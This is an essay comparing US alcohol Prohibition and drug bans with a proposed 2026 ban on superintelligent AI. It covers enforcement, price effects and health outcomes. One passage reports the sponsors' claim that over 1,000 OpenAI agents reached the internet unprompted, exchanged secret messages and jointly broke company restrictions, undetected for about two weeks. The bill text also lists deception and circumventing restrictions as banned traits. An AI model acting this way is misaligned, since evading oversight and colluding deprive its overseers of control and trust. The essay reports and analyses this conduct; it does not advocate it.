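# What alcohol prohibition and drug bans suggest about enforcing a protective ban on advanced AI

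## What the alcohol and drug bans forbade, and what an AI ban would forbid

A protective ban is a law that forbids a product or activity to a whole population, mainly to protect it from harm. The most famous example is Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933. Bans on opium, heroin, cocaine and other drugs date from the same decades, and most remain in force. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced a plan for a ban of this kind on the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, a term for AI that would exceed human abilities across most tasks.

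The alcohol and drug bans have left a long record of enforcement and evasion, and alcohol prohibition was eventually repealed. How far that record applies to AI depends partly on the materials needed to make what is banned. Anyone can make alcohol in a cellar from sugar and yeast, while the most advanced AI needs thousands of specialised chips that few companies can afford to buy and house. It also depends on what each law forbids and to whom, which varies more than the word "ban" suggests.

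### Alcohol and drugs

The Eighteenth Amendment to the US Constitution took effect in January 1920, a year after the states ratified it. It prohibited the "manufacture, sale, or transportation" of intoxicating liquors for drinking, along with their import and export. It did not mention drinking, buying or owning them. It also did not define "intoxicating" or set any penalty. Congress did both in the National Prohibition Act of October 1919, usually called the Volstead Act. The act applied to drinks with at least 0.5 per cent alcohol by volume, which included beer and wine as well as whiskey. Some supporters of the amendment had expected it to ban only spirits.

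The Volstead Act banned possession of liquor but made an exception for the home. A household could keep liquor and serve it to family and guests if it had acquired the liquor lawfully, which in practice mostly meant before the ban began. Federal agents could not get a warrant to search a private dwelling unless someone was selling liquor there or using part of it for business. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Farrar* (1930) that an ordinary purchase, even from an illegal seller, was not an offence under the act. Doctors with a permit could prescribe spirits, up to a pint per patient every ten days. Clergy could obtain wine for religious rites, and factories could still get industrial alcohol. The penalties applied to the trade. A first offence of making or selling liquor carried up to six months in prison or a $1,000 fine, which Congress raised in 1929 to as much as five years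 and $10,000. Some states went further than federal law and passed "bone-dry" laws against possession.

Drug law also began by regulating suppliers, then moved toward the user. The Harrison Act of 1914, in form a tax law, required anyone who imported, produced, sold or dispensed opium, coca or their derivatives to register, pay a small yearly tax and record transfers on official forms. Doctors could still prescribe these drugs in the course of their professional practice. But the Treasury, which enforced the act, considered that supplying an addicted patient merely to keep up the habit was not professional practice, and the Supreme Court agreed in *Webb v. United States* (1919). This turned a registration system into something close to a ban for people already dependent on these drugs.

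The Controlled Substances Act of 1970, still the core of federal drug law, sorts drugs into five schedules by their potential for abuse, their medical use and the dependence they cause. Schedule I, which includes heroin and LSD, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which may lawfully be handled only in approved research. Drugs in the other schedules are legal for people with the right registration or prescription. The act punishes making or supplying drugs without such authorization, with sentences that can now reach life in prison. It also punishes possessing them for personal use, with up to a year in prison for a first offence.

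Three United Nations treaties apply the same approach to most of the world. The Single Convention of 1961 requires governments to limit the production, trade, use and possession of narcotic drugs to medical and scientific purposes. A 1971 treaty extended controls to substances such as LSD and amphetamines. The 1988 convention on trafficking requires governments to make possession for personal consumption a criminal offence, subject to each country's constitutional principles. A heroin user today is therefore an offender, whereas US federal law in 1925 did not make drinking alcohol an offence.

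### Whom the bans protect

The alcohol and drug bans were meant to protect other people as well as users, though critics often describe such laws as paternalism. The temperance movement campaigned for decades on behalf of the wives and children of men who spent their wages on drink. The Volstead Act reflected that concern by allowing anyone whom a drunken person had injured, in body, property or means of support, to sue the illegal seller who had supplied the drink. The justification given in the Controlled Substances Act is the "health and general welfare of the American people", which can cover both users and their neighbours.

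The harms feared from AI fall mostly on people other than the user. *America Hates AI. Why Aren't Democrats Doing Anything About It?* (Wright, 2026) quotes Casar's three most pressing risks as "mass unemployment, mass surveillance, and mass destruction", and a person could suffer any of them without using a chatbot. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, and also named dangers to democratic institutions and the financial system.

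This removes one of the standard arguments against Prohibition, that adults may take risks with their own bodies. But drunkenness was a familiar sight in 1919, whereas the gravest harms of superintelligence are a forecast. The sponsors answer that the warning signs are already here. According to a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reached the internet on their own in July 2026, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This is evidence of weak control over present systems, and it makes the forecast more credible without settling how likely a catastrophe is.

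### Training, running, weights and chips

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. A computer feeds the model text, images or practice tasks, measures how far its output is from the desired result, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, or inference, means using the finished weights to answer a request. Each answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training, but a service with millions of customers still needs many machines.

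Both jobs consist of vast amounts of simple arithmetic, and AI chips are processors that do many of these calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply the electricity and cooling. This calculating power is called "compute", and a training run is usually measured by the total number of operations it takes.

The figure of 10^25 operations matters for the bills below. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that came out in 2022, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in real training. At the lower rate, 10^25 operations would take about 2,900 chips 100 days. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations to train.

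Once training ends, a model's weights are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Some developers publish their weights, and people can then run these open-weight models on their own machines. AI thus involves both large physical facilities and pure information, and lawmakers can ban training a model, building the data centres, or using the finished model.

### A ban on training

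The Sanders–Casar bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, belongs mainly to the first kind. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 September 2026 (S. 5493 in the Senate). Its main parts are a permanent prohibition and a temporary pause.

The bill prohibits building or deploying artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that one definition covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

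The bill also covers systems short of superintelligence. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The term refers to something a system can do, unlike in drug law, where a precursor is a chemical ingredient. One of the six is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. No person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six, and deployment inside a company counts. Because it bans possession, the bill is closer to the Controlled Substances Act than to the Volstead Act. These terms contain no exception like the Volstead Act's for liquor kept at home, so it would be illegal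 to keep such a system's weights even on a private server.

The pause applies to "advanced" AI, which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, according to Stan. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training exceeded that threshold, so the pause would halt work on far more than the newest models. It would begin at once and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and, Roll Call reports, win final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor the most capable systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It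 would also work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison "in some cases" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). A bootlegger on a first offence in 1920 risked six months. In their September summary, the bill's sponsors liken its penalties to the existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also threaten companies with the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

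The most specific objection concerns the breadth of the precursor list. Del Schlangen, writing in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026, argues that the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies have already built. Schlangen cites the September press release in which the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the list, and either one is enough to bring a model under the ban. Schlangen also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that models from the AI company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Schlangen concedes that one could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but points out that the word "automate"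 has no such qualifier.

Schlangen's objection, which concerns the most capable models and the permanent prohibition, is hard to answer from the bill's wording. Casar said at the bill's launch that it would not pause all AI systems, and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but these remarks about AI in general and the pause do not answer the objection. Elsewhere Casar has described the target more narrowly. In Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, a transcript of a video clip, superintelligence is AI so powerful that it goes beyond human ability "to control it or turn it off". A model that speeds up research but shuts down on command would not fit that description, but it would still be on the precursor list.

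The sponsors may not regard the bill's coverage of some present-day systems as a mistake. In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Casar then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone for the new Congress, and pointed to S. 5493 when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work. On this reading, the bill covers those systems because they are starting to do what the sponsors want to stop. The department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities might also allow existing models to become legal again, if developers could remove those capabilities reliably. But a legislator who voted for a ban on future superintelligence and got a ban on current products would have some reason to feel misled, much as people who had expected beer to stay legal did in 1920.

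The vagueness is more serious because the penalties are criminal and, as Reason points out, apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A brewer could measure the strength of a batch and know which side of 0.5 per cent it fell on. A developer can likewise count operations before a training run starts and know whether the pause applies. Precursor traits are harder to identify in advance, since developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and experts may disagree about what the tests show. Much would depend on how the new department and the courts defined the traits in practice.

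Other critics accept much of the plan but reject the permanent prohibition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, responded to the announcement on 3 September, before the full text was out. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports a federal AI agency and accepts that a pause, even of several years, may be necessary. He opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The bill has not come close to passing. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of 2026, and it lapses in January 2027 unless the sponsors introduce it again.

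### A ban on building data centres

On 25 March 2026, six months before S. 5493, Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the building of new AI data centres and the upgrading of existing ones from the day it became law. Its backers, who include Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, see the halt as a way to gain time for strong federal rules, Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

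Under the bill, a site under common ownership counts as an AI data centre if it meets either of two tests. The first is that its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. The second is that its power capacity exceeds 20 megawatts and its design includes either liquid cooling for the hardware or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack of servers. An inspector could apply the second test using an electrical plan, without knowing what the owner does with the machines. But the 2,900 chips in the calculation above would draw something like 4 megawatts, so a training run of 10^25 operations could fit in a building well under the power limit, and the government would then have to rely on the vaguer words "at scale".

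Safety rules alone would not end the moratorium. Congress would first have to pass laws requiring the federal government to review AI products before release, to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, civil rights or the future of humanity. The laws would also have to prevent job losses from AI and share the industry's wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies, their jobs would have to be union jobs, and nearby communities could reject them. One of the laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Residents worried about their bills and researchers worried about extinction can both support these conditions.

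To press other countries to pass comparable laws, the bill would require the Secretary of Commerce to block American exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without such laws. At home, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no prison terms and imposes no duty on people who use AI.

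A moratorium of this kind would cap the growth of domestic compute but leave existing data centres in use. Companies could go on training and running models in them, as households in 1920 could go on drinking the alcohol they already had. But a household's supply ran out as people drank it, while a data centre can keep working for years, until its chips wear out or become too outdated to be worth the electricity.

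### A ban on use

The third kind of ban applies to what people and organisations do with AI, whoever trained it and wherever it runs. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains several, including a ban on "social scoring", in which an authority or company rates people by their behaviour or personal traits and then treats them unfairly on that basis. These rules leave the technology itself legal. They bind the companies that supply or deploy a system, and the act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. A government could go further and forbid the public to use a service at all. That would bring AI law closest to the drug laws, which have millions of potential offenders.

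| Ban | Who must obey | What it forbids | What stays legal | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition (federal law, 1920–1933) | Makers, sellers and carriers of alcohol | Making, selling, moving, importing and exporting drink | Drinking, buying, lawful stocks at home; medical, religious and industrial use | Six months for a first offence of making or selling; five years from 1929 |
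| US drug law since 1970 | Everyone | Making, supplying or possessing listed drugs without authority | Prescribed medicines, approved research | One year for first simple possession; life for the gravest trafficking |
| S. 5493 (proposed) | Any person or company | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying systems with a precursor trait; building or deploying superintelligence; work on advanced AI during the pause | Less capable AI; advanced AI under charter after the pause | 20 years |
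| S. 4214 (proposed) | Data-centre builders and owners, hardware exporters | Building or upgrading AI data centres; exporting hardware for AI at scale to countries without similar laws | Training and running AI in existing data centres; all use by the public | None |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | Companies and public bodies that supply or deploy AI | Particular uses, such as social scoring | Other uses, under the act's remaining rules; purely personal use | None; fines instead |

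## How a ban raises prices, and what happened to drinking, drug use and health

Prohibition punished people who made and sold alcohol but not those who drank it, so it could reduce drinking mainly by making alcohol more expensive and harder to find. Drug laws punish users too, but most people in American prisons for drug offences worked in distribution, many of them in minor roles. Governments justify imprisoning them largely by the hope that a smaller supply will reduce drug use. A ban on training advanced AI would also target suppliers.

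### The risk premium

The usual explanation of how punishing sellers raises prices comes from *Risks and Prices*, a 1986 paper by the policy researchers Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman. *How Drug Enforcement Affects Drug Prices* (Caulkins and Reuter, 2010) restates it with newer evidence. Dealers want to make money, so they pass their costs on to customers. If the police seize a third of all drugs year after year, suppliers must send 1.5 kilograms for every kilogram that reaches users, and the price has to cover the half-kilogram that was seized.

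Dealers also want to be paid for the dangers of the work, much as miners earn more than people doing similar work above ground. Suppose a dealer faces a 50 per cent chance of a prison term and would not willingly serve it for less than $500,000. The dealer will want an extra $250,000 to take the job. If dealing pays less than that, some dealers quit, supply shrinks, and the price rises until the remaining dealers find the risk worth taking. The part of the price that compensates dealers for the risk of arrest, seizure and violence is called the risk premium.

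The premium can be large. A courier company would carry a kilogram of a legal product from Bogotá to Miami for less than $50, but the price of a kilogram of cocaine rose by about $13,500 on the same trip. Caulkins and Reuter break down the cost of cocaine sold in the United States in 1990 as follows.

| Component | Share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Wholesale price in Colombia | 1% |
| Importing | 12% |
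| Retail labour | 13% |
| Higher-level labour | about 3% |
| Seizures of drugs and assets | 8–11% |
| Money laundering | 2–4% |
| Packaging, processing and stock | about 2% |
| Compensation for the risk of prison | 24% |
| Compensation for physical risk | 33% |

The figure for physical risk comes from Washington in the late 1980s, when the cocaine trade there was unusually violent, so it may be too high for calmer markets. Illegality also raises ordinary business costs. Workers dilute and package cocaine by hand, even though a machine would be cheaper, because the police might find the machine.

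Because the drug costs so little at the start of the supply chain, the effect of a price rise there on the street price depends on how dealers pass it on. In an example from Caulkins and Reuter, heroin costs $50,000 a kilogram at the US border and $500,000 on the street in Chicago, and tighter border checks raise the border price to $75,000. If later dealers pass on only the extra $25,000, the street price rises by 5 per cent. If their costs rise in proportion to the value of the drug, because valuable stock attracts thieves, the street price rises by 50 per cent. Cocaine prices in the 1980s and early 1990s fitted the proportional pattern better, but they were falling at every level of the trade, perhaps for some common reason, and Caulkins and Reuter treat the question as open.

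The same reasoning applies to anyone who might train a banned AI model, but an AI engineer would have more to lose than a street dealer. The dealers whom Reuter and two colleagues studied in Washington in 1988 could earn a median of $7 an hour in legal work, so they gave up little by selling drugs. An AI engineer would give up a well-paid legal career and, under S. 5493, could risk up to 20 years in prison. Few illegal employers could pay enough to make up for that. But the premium deters only people who could be prosecuted. A foreign government that trained its own models would face no risk of arrest, so it would pay no premium.

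### From a higher price to lower consumption

How far a higher price reduces use depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by one per cent. If the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, then

Q1/Q0 = (P1/P0)^e

where P0 and Q0 are the price and quantity before the ban, and P1 and Q1 are the price and quantity under it. Suppose a ban triples the price and e is −0.5. Consumption becomes 3^−0.5, or about 0.577, of its old level, a fall of about 42 per cent. Sellers' revenue is price times quantity, so it becomes 3 × 0.577, or about 1.73 times its old level. The ban has reduced use by two-fifths and raised the illegal trade's takings by 73 per cent.

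With an elasticity of −1.5, the same tripling would cut consumption by 81 per cent and revenue by 42 per cent. Economists call demand inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, where a higher price makes buyers spend more in total.

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, applied this arithmetic to the cost of enforcement. They assume a competitive trade, in which revenue only just covers the sellers' costs, including those of prison terms and hiding from the police. When demand is inelastic, enforcement raises revenue even though users get less of the drug, so the trade uses up more labour and other resources in total.

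For example, in a market where users buy 1,000 units at $100 each and the elasticity of demand is −0.5, enforcement that raises the price by 1 per cent leads users to buy 5 fewer units, which were worth about $500 to them. The trade also uses up about $500 more than before. Society has therefore given up about $1,000 to prevent the use of 5 units, or $200 a unit, before paying for any police. Enforcement is worthwhile only if each unit does more than $200 of harm to other people, twice what the user would pay for it.

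Becker and colleagues took −0.5 as a middle estimate for illegal drugs, but warned that data were too scarce for a reliable figure and that addicts may respond more in the long run than at first. They favour a tax on legal drugs. A tax can raise the price just as much as a ban, but the government keeps the money, and the police need to pursue only sellers who evade it. On their analysis, the best tax could reduce use by more than the best-run ban. This assumes legalisation itself would not make many more people want the drug, and they concede the evidence on that is unclear.

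People disagree about how much harm superintelligence would do to others. If it has even a small chance of causing a catastrophe on the scale its opponents fear, the expected harm far exceeds what customers would pay, and the elasticity hardly matters. The test is harder to pass for the pause in S. 5493, because it would also cover models that do ordinary work. Demand for those models might be more elastic than demand for drugs, since less capable AI would stay legal and could replace them in many tasks. More elastic demand would make enforcement cheaper, but no such ban has yet produced prices that could be used to measure the elasticity.

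### How much Prohibition reduced drinking

Nobody knows exactly how much Americans drank between 1920 and 1933, because bootleggers didn't report their sales. Economists infer it from proxies, which are officially recorded figures that tend to rise and fall with drinking. The main ones are deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and admissions to mental hospitals.

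Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) used statistics of this kind to estimate that drinking first fell to about 30 per cent of its earlier level, then climbed back to 60 or 70 per cent over several years. Drinking hardly changed at repeal and took roughly another decade to return to its pre-Prohibition level. In 1932, the economist Clark Warburton had estimated a smaller reduction. Mark Thornton's 1991 paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, which judges Prohibition a failure, cites Warburton's finding that alcohol purchases may have fallen by 20 per cent between 1911–14 and 1927–30.

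Mark Moore, a Harvard policy scholar, argues in *The Real Lessons of Prohibition* that the ban worked better than its reputation suggests, and estimates that drinking fell by 30 to 50 per cent. The death rate from cirrhosis among men fell from 29.5 per 100,000 in 1911 to 10.7 in 1929. Police made half as many arrests for drunken or disorderly behaviour in 1922 as in 1916. The rate of admissions to state mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis fell from 10.1 in 1919 to 4.7 in 1928. Moore finds it remarkable that weak laws, which did not forbid drinking itself, could reduce the use of such a popular drug by more than a third.

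But Moore's figures for cirrhosis and arrests start well before 1920, and much of the improvement came before the Eighteenth Amendment took effect. The death rate from alcoholism fell from 5.8 per 100,000 people in 1916 to 1.6 in 1919 and 1.0 in 1920, then rose to 4.0 by 1927, according to yearly figures in the Schaffer Online Library of Drug Policy. Prohibition therefore looks much more successful if we compare 1916 with 1920 than if we compare 1920 with 1927. Poisonous liquor may account for some of the later deaths.

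Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, tried to separate the effect of national Prohibition from changes that had begun earlier. Cirrhosis deaths started falling slowly in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached their 1920 low by 1919. State bans seem unlikely to explain this early decline. Although 32 states had adopted one by 1919, the steepest declines came in states without a ban, including New York and Pennsylvania, and many of the state laws had large loopholes. Alabama, for instance, let any citizen import two quarts of spirits every fifteen days.

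Wartime measures are harder to dismiss as a cause of the early decline in cirrhosis. Congress stopped distillers from using foodstuffs in 1917 and the government closed the breweries in 1918, so a defender of Prohibition could fairly credit part of the decline to these wartime bans. Dills and Miron doubt this because cirrhosis began to fall long before the measures. They point to other possible causes, such as the collapse in immigration and the 1918 influenza epidemic, which killed people at risk of cirrhosis, but they do not rule out the wartime laws.

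They use a statistical model to compare cirrhosis rates across states and years, adjusting for the previous year's rate, income, alcohol taxes and the age of the population. The British cirrhosis rate serves as a stand-in for changing attitudes to drink. They conclude that national Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by about 10 to 20 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise. Results from different versions of the calculation ranged from a 31 per cent reduction to a 21 per cent increase.

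Cirrhosis is also an imperfect guide to drinking, because a damaged liver can partly recover when a person stops and new heavy drinking may take years to kill. Dills and Miron found in their American data that a 1 per cent change in drinking went with a 0.4 to 0.7 per cent change in cirrhosis deaths. At that rate, a 10 to 20 per cent fall in cirrhosis corresponds to a 14 to 43 per cent fall in drinking. The upper part of that range overlaps with Moore's estimate, so the two sides are closer than they appear from their headline numbers.

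Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, was more doubtful still, concluding that the ban had only a modest effect on drinking and may even have increased it. Miron offers three possible reasons: drinkers may have cared little about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive as forbidden fruit, or prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations cheaply. Miron finds some evidence that prices rose little.

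The best-known price figures come from the economist Irving Fisher, a leading supporter of Prohibition, who reported that beer rose by more than 700 per cent and spirits by 270 per cent. Dills and Miron point out that prices in general rose by about 75 per cent over the same period, so spirits became about 2.1 times as expensive after inflation. With a price elasticity of −0.5, consumption would fall by about 31 per cent. This calculation is rough, because estimates of the elasticity for alcohol run from almost zero for some groups to beyond −1, and because many beer drinkers switched to spirits. Most of the evidence fits a drop of between a fifth and two-fifths by the late 1920s, but there is real doubt about how much of it Prohibition caused.

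### Deaths after repeal

Repeal offers a cleaner test, because it did not happen everywhere at once. From December 1933 states could decide whether to allow alcohol, and many let counties or towns vote. *Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2017) uses these differences to study infant deaths from 1933 to 1939. It compares nearby counties in groups of three: one that allowed sales, one that stayed dry but had a neighbour that allowed them, and one that stayed dry among dry neighbours. Comparing nearby counties over the same years avoids much of the argument about what was already happening before 1920.

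In counties that allowed alcohol, infant mortality was 4.0 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, and in neighbouring dry counties it was 4.7 per cent higher. That is 2.4 and 2.8 extra deaths per 1,000 births, at a time when about 60 infants in every 1,000 died. Nationally, the estimates imply 26,960 additional infant deaths between 1934 and 1939. The increase in dry counties suggests that people crossed county lines to buy alcohol, and that a local ban could not prevent the harm.

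Jacks and colleagues had no records of what mothers drank. They infer that more women drank during pregnancy, which medical research links to low birth weight and weaker immune systems in babies. The size of the effect also depends on the statistical method. In a first draft, they estimated that infant deaths rose by about 2 per cent in counties that allowed alcohol and 3 per cent in neighbouring dry counties, a total of 13,665 deaths. The version published in the *Economic Journal* in 2021 keeps the higher figures. Repeal also reduced accidental poisonings, but in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) judge that the infant deaths outweighed this gain.

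The same economists, with a co-author, have since followed Americans born in the 1930s into old age. Between 1990 and 2004, the death rate among those born in states that had allowed alcohol again was 3.3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, with clear increases in deaths from heart disease and stroke. There was no such increase among people who were already born when alcohol returned, or in deaths from car accidents. Both findings fit an effect during pregnancy. The main comparison relies on only three states that stayed dry throughout (Kansas, Mississippi and Oklahoma), and the study again has no direct information about what mothers drank.

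Both sets of results are hard to reconcile with the view that Prohibition had no effect on drinking, because lifting a ban that had stopped working by 1933 should have changed little. Recorded alcohol consumption was also low in 1934, at 37 per cent of its pre-Prohibition peak, though the Depression had left people with less to spend and official figures excluded any remaining bootleg sales.

Even on Moore's figures, Americans under Prohibition drank at least half as much as before. Because harm from alcohol falls as drinking falls, a partly effective ban still brings part of the benefit. A ban on superintelligence may have to meet a stricter standard. If one system could cause a catastrophe, a ban that stopped two projects out of three would lower the danger or delay it, but the remaining project could still cause one.

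### What tougher enforcement adds

Banned drugs cost more than they would if they were legal, but estimates of the difference vary widely. Earlier researchers had put cocaine at 10 to 40 times its likely legal price and heroin at hundreds of times. Miron objected in *The Effect of Drug Prohibition on Drug Prices* (2003) that many of them had compared the price on the farm with the price on the street, a gap that is also large for legal goods. Cocaine sold for about 262 times the cost of its coca leaf, while an espresso sold for well over 100 times what the farmer got for the beans, and beer in a bar for more than 500 times the price of the barley.

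Miron also compared street prices with the prices of the small amounts of cocaine and heroin that companies sell legally for medicine or research, adjusting for the lack of competition among legal suppliers. Using both methods, he estimated that cocaine sold for 2 to 4 times its likely legal price and heroin for 6 to 19 times. The gap is smaller than earlier work implied, partly because illegal dealers avoid taxes, safety rules and advertising costs, which he estimates make up about half the price of a legal product.

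Becker and colleagues propose replacing bans with taxes. Miron notes that taxes on alcohol and cigarettes can double or triple prices without creating an illegal market. A tax of that size might raise the price of cocaine nearly as much as the ban does, but it would raise the price of heroin much less than the ban does.

American experience suggests that tougher enforcement of an existing ban may not push prices up further. Caulkins and Reuter think it plausible that a cocaine seller in 2005 faced more than five times the risk of prison that a seller faced in 1985. Yet cocaine, adjusted for purity and inflation, cost a quarter as much. Consumption did not rise as the price fell. The estimated number of chronic cocaine users fell by about a third between 1988 and 2000, as people who had started young grew older, quit or died.

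Caulkins and Reuter offer several reasons why the risk premium may have shrunk while the risk of prison grew. Violence among dealers probably declined, so they needed less compensation for it. People who left prison found few legal jobs because of their criminal records, so they went back to dealing and replaced dealers the police had just arrested. Many dealers also misjudge the risk or give little weight to a punishment that may come years later.

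Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research in *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* and found little evidence that a higher risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises prices, even at the level of the trade that police target. They add that the studies are few and have serious methodological problems. Police tend to step up enforcement when a market is growing, which can hide an effect on prices.

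A 1986 American law provides one of the more direct tests of whether harsher penalties reduce drug use. It set the same minimum sentence for crack as for a hundred times as much powder cocaine. *Mandatory minimum sentencing policies and cocaine use in the U.S., 1985–2013* compares survey answers from before and after the change. The odds of using crack fell by 28 per cent, but that drop could have been due to chance, and powder cocaine use and prescription drug misuse also declined. The comparison therefore shows no separate effect of the harsher penalties on crack use.

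Marijuana is a weaker test, though critics often cite it. *The war on marijuana* reports that the drug's real price fell by 16 per cent after 1992 while arrests rose. But most of those arrests were for possession, and Caulkins and Reuter point out that very few led to a jail sentence, so the arrests added little to sellers' risk.

British research is consistent with the American studies of cocaine. *Analysis of the UK Government’s 10-Year Drugs Strategy* finds some evidence that a smaller supply raises prices, but little that arresting dealers or seizing drugs reduces supply for long. Caulkins and Reuter conclude that a ban with modest enforcement, perhaps at the 1980 American level, brings most of the benefit, and that harsher enforcement costs more without raising prices much further. Aziani (2026), in a recent account of Reuter's work, still presents this as one of its main findings.

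New markets may be an exception. When a drug has few users, buyers and sellers struggle to find each other, and a small police effort puts each dealer at considerable risk. If the market then grows tenfold while enforcement grows fivefold, the risk per dealer halves, and the market becomes harder to shrink. Caulkins and Reuter admit that there is little direct evidence for this, because prevented drug epidemics can't be counted. They note that communist China suppressed a mass opium market in the 1950s through coercion, and they know of no democracy that has done anything similar.

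On this reasoning, the best time to ban superintelligence is before anyone has built it or found customers for it. But if Schlangen is right that leading companies have already built models with the precursor traits in S. 5493, a ban on those traits would begin by taking existing models away from their owners.

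## How illegal sellers adapt: stronger products, poisoning and violence

Estimates of how much alcohol or heroin people used under a ban give little information about the quality of either drug or how the trade worked. Illegal sellers choose products that are easy to hide, and their customers have no label or inspector to rely on. Buyers and sellers also cannot take each other to court. Critics of bans argue that the resulting harm can outweigh the benefit of lower consumption.

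### Stronger drinks and drugs

A bootlegger's chance of arrest depends largely on how much liquid there is to hide, and hardly at all on how much alcohol is in it. Suppose a bootlegger wants $80 for the risk of driving 100 litres of drink into a city, and pure alcohol costs $4 a litre to produce, whether as beer or as whiskey. The price of a litre of pure alcohol is then

p = c + r/s

where c is the production cost, r is the payment for risk on each litre of liquid (here $0.80), and s is the strength of the drink. For beer at 5 per cent, p is 4 + 0.80/0.05, or $20. For whiskey at 40 per cent, it is 4 + 0.80/0.40, or $6. The ban has multiplied the price of alcohol in beer by five but raised the price of alcohol in whiskey by only half. A dollar used to buy the same amount of alcohol in either drink, and now buys more than three times as much in whiskey. If the police become stricter, r rises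 and the gap widens.

In 1986 the marijuana campaigner Richard Cowan called this tendency the "iron law of prohibition", meaning that tougher enforcement leads to stronger drugs. Mark Thornton applied it to alcohol in a paper for the Cato Institute. Americans had spent about as much on beer as on spirits before Prohibition, but bootleggers produced almost only spirits and fortified wine. Thornton argues that people drank more spirits than before the ban, even though they drank less alcohol overall. Each kind of drink also became stronger. Most estimates put Prohibition-era drinks at at least one and a half times the strength of those sold before or after. Drinks became weaker again after repeal, which suggests that the ban was responsible, because a long-term shift in taste towards strong liquor would probably have continued.

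Home-brewed beer survived, as we would expect if the difficulty with beer was transporting it. Brandy prices fit the theory less well. Brandy is about as strong as whiskey, but its price rose by 433 per cent in Irving Fisher's figures, compared with 270 per cent for spirits, so bulk cannot have been the only influence on prices.

Opium users had already made a similar switch after Congress banned imports of smoking opium in 1909. Many of them turned to morphine and heroin, which took up less space and had no strong smell. Fentanyl, which the Belgian chemist Paul Janssen first made in 1960 as a painkiller for surgery, is far more compact. It is roughly 50 times as strong as heroin, so an envelope holding 20 grams can replace a kilogram of heroin, and making it requires no poppy fields. From about 2013, traffickers mixed it into the American heroin supply, and later they pressed it into counterfeit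 pills. Overdose deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 3,100 in 2013 to about 74,000 in 2022.

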